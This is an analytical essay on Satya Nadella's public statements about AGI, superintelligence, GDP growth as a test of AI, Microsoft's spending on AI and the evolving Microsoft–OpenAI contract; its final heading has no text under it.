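# Satya Nadella's public views on AGI, superintelligence and AI risk

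## What Nadella means by AGI and superintelligence

Satya Nadella has been the chief executive of Microsoft since 2014. The company's products include the Windows operating system, the Office programs, Xbox games and the code-hosting site GitHub. Its cloud service, Azure, rents out computing from data centers in more than 60 regions. Microsoft also sells AI, mostly as Copilot, an assistant built into many of its products. In 2019 it formed an alliance with OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and it has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Microsoft also trains its own models. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the alliance had lost its early lead and both companies were trying to catch up in a field that included Google, Anthropic and Meta.

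Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at cognitive tasks, though writers disagree about how many. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, define it as a system as capable as an individual human at most such tasks. Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that AGI is commonly taken to mean AI that matches people at all tasks, and he reserves the word superintelligence for AI that far exceeds human performance. Much of Nadella's objection to the word AGI depends on this difference between "most" and "all". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

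### Cognitive labor as a moving target

In his 2017 book, Nadella wrote that people might be "birthing a new species, one whose intelligence may have no upper limits". In *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted this line to him and asked whether he expected superhuman intelligence during his time as chief executive. Without defending or retracting the line, Nadella remarked that Suleyman used the same phrase, and said that people have to be able to trust AI before anyone makes a claim as big as a new species. He also argued that societies give property, rights and liability to humans, so even the most powerful AI works with authority that some person has delegated to it. When Patel asked again whether superhuman intelligence might be the biggest thing in his career, Nadella talked about wages, saying that a democracy can't stay stable with "a return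 on capital and no return on labor". He gave no date or probability in either answer.

Near the end of the interview Patel said he still couldn't tell whether Nadella thought AGI was "a thing", and offered a definition: something that automates all cognitive labor, anything anybody can do on a computer. Nadella's complaint was with the definition. Cognitive labor, he said, "is not a static thing". His argument runs roughly as follows:

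1. At any given time there is a stock of cognitive tasks that people do for a living.
2. AI could probably automate today's stock.
3. When it does, people move to a higher-level task, which includes directing and checking the automated work.
4. AI may later take over that task too, but by then a further one has appeared.
5. So the day on which AI has automated all cognitive labor never comes.

Nadella used email as his example, saying that nobody's goal in life is to triage an inbox, so an AI agent could do it. The agent would then return three drafts for a person to review, which is a job at "a different abstraction" from sorting the mail. Earlier in the conversation, he had described a new kind of inbox through which "millions of agents" would send their human manager exceptions, notifications and requests for instructions. He therefore warned against confusing the knowledge worker with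 the knowledge work. When Patel asked whether AI would ever review the drafts too, Nadella replied, "It may", and added that there would then be something else for people to do.

This is sound enough as history. Nadella recalled that before the personal computer, a multinational company made its forecasts by circulating faxes and interoffice memos. Spreadsheets and email replaced that process, and people kept forecasting. But a spreadsheet can't learn its user's job. New tasks keep people in work only if people can do them and machines can't, at least for a while. AGI in Patel's sense could take up each new task as soon as it appeared, so step 4 needs a reason why machines will always lag behind. Nadella offers only the precedent of earlier tools, which couldn't learn new tasks.

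Patel objected that people could end up like horses, which are still good for some things, such as crossing terrain that a car can't, but which nobody employs by the millions. Nadella answered that this concerns "one very narrow dimension" of human life. He said that people have valued what we now call cognitive labor for only about 200 years, and that if quantum computers and AI together discover new materials, that doesn't diminish the other things humans can do. He asked why powerful cognitive machines couldn't exist alongside people who keep their "cognitive agency".

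This doesn't meet the objection. Horses could still do everything they had done before the car arrived, but people no longer had a reason to pay for their keep. Patel never denied that people would keep their abilities, so a reply has to explain why anyone would go on paying for them. Nadella had offered the beginnings of one earlier in the interview, when he guessed that societies would come to value different kinds of work, such as a physical therapist's, as today's prized skills became commodities. He allowed that this might be naive. His case is also helped by the fact that people, unlike horses, vote and make laws, and he did describe the need for a return on labor as a "rate limiter" on deployment. That suggests societies might refuse to let machines displace people, but it doesn't address whether machines could.

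The term AGI continued to annoy Nadella. In the same interview, he dismissed companies' announcements of AGI milestones and proposed 10 percent economic growth as the test instead. In October 2025, he said that he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the term had become "nonsensical", according to *Satya Nadella Live on TBPN* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of his appearance on a technology talk show.

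### An amplifier, an angel and a superintelligence team

Nadella offered his own picture of AI instead in November 2025, when Patel interviewed him a second time, in Atlanta, for *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. He took it from Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who won the Turing Award, the field's highest honor. Reddy's view is that AI should be either a "guardian angel" or a "cognitive amplifier". Nadella didn't explain the difference, but presumably a guardian angel looks after a person and a cognitive amplifier extends what a person can think through. He had already used the idea of an amplifier in February, when he said that AI with a very long memory could make up for what the economist Herbert Simon called bounded rationality, the limits on how much anyone can take in and weigh.

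"If I view it that way, I view it as a tool," he told Patel. He said that one could get "very mystical" about AI because it does things that only humans did before, but that many technologies had done the same.

Nadella's picture of AI as an amplifier classifies AI by its use to a person, not by how capable it is. Both a pocket calculator and a machine far cleverer than its owner would fit. Nadella can therefore keep the picture whatever machines become able to do, which makes it a poor guide to what he expects. Patel tried to get past this by asking who would collect the profit if, in five, ten or twenty years, a machine produced "Satya tokens", output as valuable as Nadella's own (tokens are the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes). Nadella answered partly by asking whether humans, and the tokens they produce, would get more leverage, so he was still describing a person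 with a better machine rather than a machine in his place.

Later in that conversation, however, Nadella went further. When Patel pressed him on whether the AI analyst Microsoft was building into Excel was a tool for a human to use, he said no, it was "completely autonomous". He described one world in which a person directs everything through Copilot and its agents, and another in which a company gives an AI agent its own computer and leaves it to work. He expected Microsoft's business of selling tools to end users to become largely one of supplying infrastructure to such agents, with charges per agent as well as per user. It is hard to describe an agent as amplifying a person when it works alone at a job an analyst used to do.

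He also promised to build "a first-class superintelligence team" to do research in preparation for the "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs" still needed on the way to superintelligence. A new agreement with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. On November 6, 2025, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, in an essay.

Suleyman's essay is franker about danger than Nadella usually is. He says a superintelligence would have an open-ended ability of "learning to learn" and would probably keep improving. Its makers would have to keep it contained (secured and controlled) and aligned forever, and he writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer for how to do that. He proposes instead to build "humanist superintelligence", meaning systems that work on particular problems, with limited autonomy and under human control. His main example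 is medical. The New England Journal of Medicine prints a diagnostic puzzle in every issue, and Microsoft's system MAI-DxO solved 85 percent of them, while human doctors solve about 20 percent at best. He argues that such systems are easier to align and contain because they are limited to one domain. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that it would be "a crazy suicide mission" to accelerate at all costs.

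MAI-DxO probably isn't superintelligence by the essay's own account, because it is extremely good at one kind of puzzle but some way from a general ability to learn anything. The first application on Suleyman's list, a companion that helps everyone to learn, act and be productive, isn't confined to any domain, so the argument that narrow systems are safer doesn't cover it. Goldman and Kahn called the industry's use of the word "better marketing than science", since no such system existed. Still, the essay agrees with Nadella's main point that AI is a tool as long as it stays subordinate, however capable it becomes. Microsoft went on to release seven models in June 2026 that it had trained from scratch, without other models as teachers. Nadella discussed them in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*.

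### Does he believe in AGI?

Some listeners have concluded that Nadella doesn't believe in AGI. In his notes to the February 2025 interview, Patel says that Nadella explains "why he doesn't believe in AGI". *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this at more length, drawing on both interviews.

Its main evidence is an exchange from November 2025 about continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from its work after release. Patel imagined copies of one model learning every job in the economy and pooling what they learned. Nadella said that if a single model saw all the data and learned continuously, that would be "game set match", but he didn't expect it to happen in every domain, country and market segment at once. This is a forecast about market share, and it is compatible with several AGIs from several companies.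 A commenter under the post made much the same point, arguing that humans are general intelligences, yet nobody would staff the whole economy with copies of one clever man even if copying were cheap.

The post also wrongly reports that Nadella said no to an AI on Microsoft's board. In the transcript, Patel asked whether an AI could ever have the judgment to be a useful adviser there. Nadella avoided the question about a board seat and talked warmly about an agent that keeps meetings on topic.

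The moving-target argument is the post's best remaining evidence, but it counts against AGI only on the strict definition, which includes the word "all". On the looser definition, AI that matches a person at most cognitive tasks, Nadella had conceded nearly everything when he said that AI could probably automate today's knowledge work. The post's closing claim, that Nadella doesn't expect AGI "anytime soon", is more modest than its title and seems about right for 2025. He thought five to eight breakthroughs were still missing, so he wasn't expecting superintelligence the next year, though by then he was setting up a team to look for those breakthroughs.

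### "AGI-pilled"

A year later, Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled", believers' slang for having converted to the idea of AGI. He was speaking to reporters in San Francisco in November 2026, after his keynote at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) quotes The Verge's report of the session at length. Nadella said he was AGI-pilled "in the sense that at an economy level" one has to ask how AGI would change the organization of the political economy. He was taking AGI's arrival as a premise and asking who would then hold wealth and power, without predicting when it would arrive.

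Nadella told the reporters that nobody in a democracy could win an election "if there's only capital and there's no labor", a sharper version of his remark to Patel about returns on capital and labor. But he now took the loss of the work itself more seriously. In February 2025 he asked why anyone should worry that all cognitive labor would go away. In November 2026 he raised the worry himself, and asked what a firm would be for if a model learned everything it saw and "all of human capital collapses into token capital". Human capital is the skill of a firm's staff, and token capital is his term for the AI capability that a firm builds and owns. He presented this as a danger only if a single company's model won everything. The scenario closely resembles Patel's story about the horses, but this time Nadella didn't say that another task would turn up.

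He also held to the view that AI is a tool on the question of whether frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude are conscious. "I don't think so," he said, adding that he followed Suleyman, who holds that companies should not give models rights or treat them as though they might have moral status. Anthropic takes that possibility seriously as a matter of principle. Suleyman had criticized the company for talking about Claude as though it were conscious in Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, an interview from June 2026, and he told The Verge that Anthropic's team had "wireheaded" themselves, meaning that they had short-circuited their own sense of reward. Nadella was milder, calling it "a good debate" and saying he wasn't "dogmatic", before moving on to how an economy can spread the technology broadly, which he considers more important.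 His position fits poorly with the "new species" of 2017. He gave no argument against machine consciousness, but his position doesn't need one, because a system could in principle match people at every task without experiencing anything.

### The word "superintelligence"

Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Trump has said that anyone who doesn't use the new term is "the enemy". The word normally refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but Trump applies it to existing AI. Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, described the change as part of an effort by the president and technology executives to shift the public story about AI.

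Nadella adopted Trump's proposal to call AI "superintelligence". He used the term repeatedly in an October 10 post that called for an "emergency brake" on the technology, according to InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge. Elon Musk and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, announced new product or company names to match. The summary describes these moves as another attempt by technology leaders to get on good terms with the administration. By early November, Nadella was defending the term as a way to describe AI, according to Quasim's *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks* (2026).

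Whether flattery explains it is hard to establish from outside, but Nadella's consistency is easier to judge. In November 2025 he regarded superintelligence as several breakthroughs away, and Microsoft had a team working to reach it. If the word now covers AI in general, it can no longer name that goal, or what Suleyman has warned about containing. Using the word this way also does what Nadella objected to in February 2025, when he complained of companies awarding themselves AGI milestones. Here a company can claim the milestone through the name alone, without passing even a test of its own choosing. In his October post, Nadella does at least take the alarming sense of the word seriously by asking for an emergency brake.

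His own advice to customers is much less grand. In an essay on "two frontiers of intelligence", he tells firms to ask "how much intelligence the task is worth" before they choose a model, and says AI is already capable enough for much office work. Constantin (2026) covered the essay on December 6 in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs*.

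## Economic growth as the test of AI

Nadella proposed his growth test in February 2025, when Patel asked him about Microsoft's AI revenue. Patel said Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI and, if the trend held, would earn $130 billion a year in about four years. He asked what the company would do with all that intelligence, and whether it wouldn't need AGI to earn so much. Nadella replied that before he got to Microsoft's revenue, "the first thing we have to observe is GDP growth". GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

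Nadella argued that if intelligence becomes cheap and abundant, the big winners should be the industries that use it, and that technology companies will be fine once productivity rises elsewhere. "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me," he said. The real benchmark, in his view, was "the world growing at 10%". An AI benchmark is usually a fixed set of problems for scoring models, and hacking one means scoring well without having the ability it is meant to measure. Nadella's "us" included Microsoft, whose contract with OpenAI reportedly defined AGI by profit.

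Nadella was already worried about slow growth in January 2024. When an interviewer raised the fear that AI would eliminate jobs, he answered that lagging productivity growth was among the biggest problems of most developed economies (Fortune, 2024).

### What 10 percent would mean

Nadella gave several figures in the same answer, and they amount to different tests. The best known is 10 percent growth for the whole world. Just before it, he said that growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution "means to me, 10%, 7%, developed world, inflation-adjusted, growing at 5%". Perhaps he meant that 7 percent growth in money terms, less 2 percent inflation, leaves 5 percent, but he didn't explain. Rich countries produce roughly 60 percent of the world's output at market prices. If they grew at 5 percent, all other countries together would have to grow at more than 17 percent for world growth to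 reach 10 percent. AI could therefore raise the developed world's growth to 5 percent and still leave world growth far below 10 percent.

He also got the starting point wrong. He put the developed world's growth at about 2 percent and said that "if you adjust for inflation it's zero", though he also said that he wasn't an economist. The growth rates that governments and newspapers quote are normally for real GDP, which is already adjusted for inflation, so Nadella subtracted inflation twice. Growth of 2 percent is still slow, as he complained, but his 5 percent target is about two and a half times rich countries' current rate.

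At 2 percent growth, an economy doubles in about 35 years. At 5 percent it takes 14 years, at 7 percent 10 years, and at 10 percent 7 years. Patel worked out that 10 percent growth in a $100 trillion world economy is an extra $10 trillion a year. The world already grows at about 3 percent, so AI's contribution in the first year would be nearer $7 trillion. With compounding, the world would be producing about $260 trillion a year after ten years at 10 percent, against $134 trillion at 3 percent.

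Growth during the Industrial Revolution never came close to this rate. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by roughly 1 percent a year in the late eighteenth century and about 2 percent in the early nineteenth, and some of that was population growth. The period was revolutionary because growth continued for generations.

In November 2025, Nadella told Patel that he would love to compress what happened in 200 years of the Industrial Revolution into 20, "if we're lucky". That remark helps make sense of his 10 percent figure. If output grew by 1 percent a year for 200 years, it would multiply by about 7.3, and doing the same in 20 years would take growth of about 10.5 percent a year, close to Nadella's figure. The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, though. With 2 percent growth over the 200 years, the compressed rate would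 be nearly 22 percent.

### Why he watches growth

The best argument for the test is that a technology can be impressive long before it is worth much. Nadella told Patel that in the Industrial Revolution growth appeared only "after 70 years of diffusion", meaning the spread of a technology through ordinary firms and countries until it changes how work is done. He thinks AI is spreading faster, but that firms still have to change their workflows and what their staff produce, as they did when spreadsheets replaced faxed forecasts.

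His model for this is Lean, a method manufacturers use to study a process from end to end, cut waste and keep improving it. He said in February 2025 that managers in sales, finance and supply chains would have to do the same for office work, and that this "is going to take its time". An AI model's exam scores don't measure whether managers have started.

Exam scores also become less useful over time. SWE-bench Verified was once the standard test of whether a model could fix real software bugs. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. AI companies cannot train a model on next year's GDP, and the figure comes from government statisticians, who do not sell AI.

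### What the test would miss

By Nadella's own account of the Industrial Revolution, however, growth can lag decades behind the technology that causes it, so someone who applied his test to the steam engine in 1800 would have concluded that the engine didn't matter much.

The delay is a nuisance for investors but a much more serious problem for anyone who wants warning of danger. A model that can break into a power company's network, or help somebody make a pathogen, can do so before it has added anything to GDP. If governments waited for 10 percent growth before taking advanced AI seriously, they could be many years late. Nadella was talking about company announcements and never proposed that governments wait. His test is sound enough for deciding whether AI has changed the economy, but it is a poor guide to what a given system can do.

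Growth has causes other than AI. China grew at close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after 1978, largely by moving people from farms into factories and adopting existing technology from elsewhere. The AI boom also raises GDP directly, because building a data center counts as investment (less any imported equipment) whether or not anybody uses the computers. Nadella presumably wouldn't count this, since he said that the growth "can't just be supply-side", but it is included in the headline figure. Laws or strikes could also hold growth down while the models kept improving.

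Patel objected that AI would have to be something like AGI to pass this test. He said that growth of 10 percent would soon mean tens of trillions of dollars in new value, while the world's wages total around $60 trillion, so AI would have to automate or supplement labor on a huge scale. Nadella answered with his remarks about returns on capital and labor, and didn't dispute Patel's inference.

Patel is probably right about the 10 percent version. Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, discussed some optimistic forecasts for the United States on the World Economic Forum's podcast. Goldman Sachs expects full adoption of AI to raise GDP by a total of 15 percent. In the positive scenario from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the gain is 10 percent over a decade, or a little under one percentage point a year. An economy growing at Nadella's 10 percent would add Goldman's 15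 percent in about 18 months. Under the OECD's scenario, American growth might rise from 2 percent to 3. Most economists would consider that a very big deal, but it would fail every version of Nadella's test.

Nadella can't really offer 10 percent growth as a more practical alternative to AGI, because growth that fast, sustained across the world, would be some of the best evidence that AGI had arrived. The 5 percent test for rich countries is easier to pass and might not require AGI, so passing it wouldn't settle whether anyone had built it.

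### If he believed it, why not spend more?

Patel also thought Nadella's budget didn't fit his rhetoric. Microsoft was spending about $80 billion on data centers. Patel asked why it wasn't spending $800 billion if the world economy might soon grow at 10 percent and computing power would be the main bottleneck.

"That is correct," Nadella said, but he explained that he wouldn't do so because at some point "the supply and demand have to map". He therefore watches Microsoft's revenue from inference, or running finished models for customers. Supply and demand needn't match at every moment, but he wants proof that earlier investment has produced sales before he invests again, "maybe exponentially".

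Patel pointed out that railway builders hadn't waited for ticket revenue, and that Microsoft itself had backed OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella replied. Patel said that even some chance of multiplying the world's growth rate by five or ten ought to justify spending hundreds of billions. Nadella answered that computing power is useful to him only if it can serve the next big model as well as train it. He expected other companies and countries to build too much, and said he was "thrilled" to be able to lease their capacity in 2027 and 2028, when he expected prices to be lower.

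This is a reasonable answer about timing, but it doesn't address how large the gain could be. Patel was arguing from expected value, where a small chance of an enormous gain can justify a large bet. Nadella could have given a better reply from his own premises by arguing that if most of the gains go to the firms that use AI, the company that builds the data centers collects only a share of those trillions and should limit its investment to match.

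Events since then have so far favored Dwarkesh Patel on the quantity. By November 2025 Dylan Patel, an analyst who joined the second interview, expected the big cloud companies to make $500 billion in capital investments the following year. In January 2026 a shortage of computing power left Azure's revenue slightly below expectations, according to 卜's *微软CEO深度访谈*, a Chinese report on Nadella's June interview with Stratechery. Nadella said in that interview that Microsoft had made hard choices about who got the scarce chips. It had passed up easy money from selling raw computing power to new AI labs and kept the capacity for business customers, its own products and its own research.

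In July, Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve. Its executives told Business Insider that Copilot was getting capacity ahead of Azure's customers, while the company raised its cloud sales quotas by 30 percent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN*). The shortage is awkward for Nadella, who had argued for letting demand set the pace, though the glut he was looking forward to may still arrive in 2027 or 2028.

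### Capable models, ordinary growth

In a blog post about the year ahead, published on December 29, 2025, Nadella wrote that AI had passed its discovery phase and was entering one of "widespread diffusion" (quoted in Windows Central). He also described a "model overhang", in which "capability is outpacing our current ability to use it" (quoted in Chopra 2025, *Microsoft CEO Nadella warns of AI 'model overhang' in 2026*). He proposed building better systems around the models, in which developers would combine several models and agents, manage their memory and access rights, and work around their odd failures (The Decoder, *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*). GamesRadar suggested that some of the post might be bait for nervous investors.

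The overhang explains how AI could be powerful while economic growth stays ordinary. It also weakens the growth test, because if AI's capabilities can grow faster than people put them to use, slow growth is no evidence that AI lacks capability.

Three weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Nadella told Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology firms, because the boom would then be "purely supply side" (Fortune, 2026). He urged business leaders to change their workflows along with the technology.

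By the summer he sounded more worried. On the New York Times podcast Hard Fork in June, he said that if the economy grows by only 2 percent then AI has lost the game, according to 凤凰网's *微软CEO纳德拉* (2026), a Chinese summary. In July, Fareed Zakaria asked him on CNN whether AI was a bubble. Nadella didn't deny it, and said productivity had to become growth across the whole economy, or else "we're not going to have this movie end well", Stanciuc reports. In 2025 he had used growth to challenge other people's claims about AGI, but now he was treating it as a condition his own industry had to meet.

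The industry does not appear to have been close to meeting Nadella's test of 10 percent growth. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast real growth for 2026 of 3.1 percent for the world and about 1.6 percent for advanced economies. World growth would have to be more than three times that forecast to reach 10 percent. In a McKinsey survey from August 2026, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, no more than before.

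Meanwhile, the models improved greatly. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, the month after Nadella proposed his test, the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found in 88 hours. The Riemann hypothesis, an even more famous problem about prime numbers, was proved with AI assistance in November.

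Someone who judged AI only by economic growth would have missed nearly all of this, though the proofs alone might have led them to expect an economic boom that hadn't come. Nadella was right that growth and proofs are different things, and that companies shouldn't present one as the other.

### The price of a good enough answer

In his December essay *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence*, Nadella (2026) writes, "Intelligence is an input to economic growth, not a measure of it." He distinguishes building more capable models from building useful things with them, and devotes the essay to the second. Progress there means that a firm pays less for a result it can verify, or gets a better result for the same money.

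The theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that there is a best amount of information to look for. A shopper comparing prices gains less from each extra shop, and should stop when another visit would cost more than it is likely to save. Nadella thinks firms should buy intelligence the same way, spending most where results vary widely and the stakes are high.

In practice this often means a smaller model. Microsoft and its customers use "decision engines", classifiers that pick from a fixed set of options in milliseconds, to decide whether a job needs a large language model. Unilever, the consumer goods company, started with a frontier model to process trade claims. It then built its own benchmark, collected records of the work and tuned open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, until they did about as well as the frontier model for a fraction of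 the cost. Nadella observes that processing a claim doesn't get harder every time a new model comes out.

Nadella's emphasis has shifted slightly toward making intelligence cheaper, which is mostly what the essay is about. In February 2025, Patel told him that intelligence was already so cheap that he would rather pay a hundred times more for a smarter model. Nadella said that it had to get both better and cheaper. He gave the example of India, where Microsoft had sold few servers but found a far bigger market once customers could rent computing by the hour or the month.

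Its advice is good for an office manager, but it makes 10 percent growth harder to picture. Cheaper claims processing saves Unilever money, but even many such savings probably wouldn't double the world's output in seven years. Nadella answers that savings are only the beginning, because firms designed many of their workflows around the limits of human time and attention and can now rethink them. The growth would have to come from those redesigned workflows, whereas Unilever's example is an existing workflow made cheaper.

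In *Microsoft's CEO thinks AI's future depends on a single outcome*, Hunt (2026) finds the argument strong but convenient for the company that sells Copilot. The argument does suit Microsoft, which has been behind in the race for the most capable models and sells Copilot partly by subscription, so it keeps more of each fee when a cheaper model does the work. But Azure also charges for computing by use, and customers who switch to smaller models use less of it. Nadella is betting that lower prices will bring in enough new work to make up the difference.

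## The OpenAI partnership and the danger of one dominant model

Microsoft was behind in training its own models partly because Nadella decided in 2019 to supply computing power for OpenAI's. OpenAI was then a research lab with no products, convinced that models would keep improving if it trained them with far more computing power. In Stratechery's May 2024 *An Interview with Satya Nadella About Aligning Microsoft and AI*, Nadella said OpenAI believed this more firmly than anybody, "even including people inside Microsoft", and called his decision to supply the computing power an unconventional bet.

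Nadella testified about Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in May 2026, in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI. Musk accused the company and Altman of betraying its charitable mission, and Microsoft of helping them. Nadella said Microsoft's funding had been commercial from the beginning, Quartz (2026) reported. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board had projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures but said the return could just as easily have been zero. The investments "worked out well because we took the risk", he told the jury, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

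Nadella worried more about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI than about the financial risk. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, he warned in an internal email against repeating IBM's mistake, with OpenAI in Microsoft's old role. IBM had let the young Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computer, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. In court Nadella called the investment a "one-way door", because Microsoft couldn't build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers. GeekWire quotes him as saying Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", so he wanted access to OpenAI's intellectual property and wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge.

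That dependency caused a crisis on November 17, 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman without warning Nadella. Nadella tried to hire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to keep them from joining Google or Musk or starting their own company. He also had to reassure Microsoft's customers. "We are below them, above them and around them," he said of OpenAI to the journalist Kara Swisher. Musk's lawyer later read the line back to him as possible evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he meant the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had its position in AI if OpenAI had imploded, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

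Both readings could be right, since a company that can carry on without its partner also has a lot of influence over it. After Altman's return, Nadella objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he had suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, which the board was free to ignore.

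### AGI as a contract term

However, when the alliance began in 2019, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onward. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is hard to use in a contract because it doesn't specify how to measure this. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025).

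In 2023 the companies apparently agreed to measure AGI by profit, according to documents The Information reported on in December 2024. OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft was one of those investors and was aiming for $92 billion, so most of the total was presumably Microsoft's. In effect, OpenAI could take its technology away from Microsoft only once it had systems that could earn enough to pay Microsoft its share.

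This test protects an investor well but is a poor measure of intelligence. A mediocre chatbot with enough advertising might pass, and a system that outdid every scientist could fail if nobody could make money from it.

On October 28, 2025, the companies took the decision out of OpenAI's hands. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published, the trigger worked like this:

1. OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI.
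2. An independent panel of experts checks the declaration.
3. If the panel agrees, OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft ends. So do Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure's position as the only cloud through which other companies' software can call OpenAI's models.
4. Microsoft also loses its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would run out in 2030 anyway.
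5. Microsoft keeps its rights to models and products through 2032, including models that OpenAI builds after AGI.

The last term mattered most to Microsoft, because a declaration of AGI could no longer end its access to the technology. The deal also left Microsoft with about 27 percent of OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

Neither company named the panel's members or published its criteria. In a joint podcast, Nadella and Altman made clear that they didn't share a definition of AGI or a timeline, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Around the same time, Nadella called the term "nonsensical" on TBPN. The Decoder found it ironic that both men disparaged the term while billions of dollars depended on its definition.

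Nadella had a financial interest in AGI being declared later, since Microsoft would collect a fifth of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. His dislike of AGI announcements served that interest, but the contract is also a good example of what he was complaining about, because before the panel was introduced, OpenAI had the power to declare AGI and stood to gain from doing so.

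The new procedure lasted six months. In a joint statement on February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft still described the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it as unchanged (OpenAI 2026). On April 27 they amended the deal again. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, and OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress" (Microsoft 2026). The total is now capped, at $38 billion according to The Information. At 20 percent of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue.

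Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. This is an inference, since the announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but the phrase has no other obvious purpose. So by the time Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled" in November, Microsoft would probably have lost little or nothing from a declaration of AGI.

### Why he expects several winners

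Nadella didn't expect OpenAI, or anyone else, to win the whole market. He told Stratechery in May 2024 that very few markets are winner-take-all. He had learned this in the server business, where databases, operating systems and web servers each had two or three major suppliers. When he was building Azure, investors told him that Amazon had already won the cloud. He told Patel in February 2025 that he knew from competing with Oracle and IBM that "buyers will not tolerate winner-take-all". Corporate IT departments, he said, insist on several suppliers. He makes an exception for some consumer products, such as ChatGPT.

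The cloud is too favorable a precedent for a market with several AI suppliers. Azure and Amazon rent out much the same services, so a customer gives up little by using both. If one AI model did a job far better than the rest, a company that insisted on a second supplier would get worse results and might lose out to a rival that didn't. Nadella acknowledged this in November 2025, when he told Patel that a model better than all others "with massive distance" would take the whole market.

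He relies on open-source models to keep that distance small. A leading lab may suffer a "winner's curse", he said, because after all its hard work and innovation it is "one copy away from that being commoditized". He sees this copying happening through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, data, memory and permissions. A company that owns the scaffolding collects data on how people do their work. It can train an open model on that data and move most of its tasks to that model. GitHub Copilot already has an "auto" setting that picks a model for each task, so users may hardly notice when one lab's model replaces another's.

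The analyst Dylan Patel countered with his estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen during 2025 from well below 40 percent to more than 60 percent, although there were more open Chinese models than ever. Nadella answered that if a lab charged too much, he would use its model "for a while" and then substitute another. The margins were evidence against that, at least in 2025. But several companies can earn high margins in the same market, as they do in cloud computing, and Nadella's argument requires only that no single company win.

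The last check Nadella sees on a dominant model is government. If AI is as powerful as people make it out to be, he said in February 2025, "the state is not going to sit around and wait" for private companies. In November he added that countries would want several models, at least one of them open, so that they could move their data elsewhere. Dylan Patel objected that countries also want their own chips, but that cars and refrigerators everywhere still contain chips from Taiwan. Nadella replied that governments had learned the value of resilience and would build it, though not quickly.

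This is probably the strongest of his checks if AI becomes very powerful, but a government might not use its power to keep the market open. It might instead back the leading company as a national champion, or take it over.

### A model that learns every job

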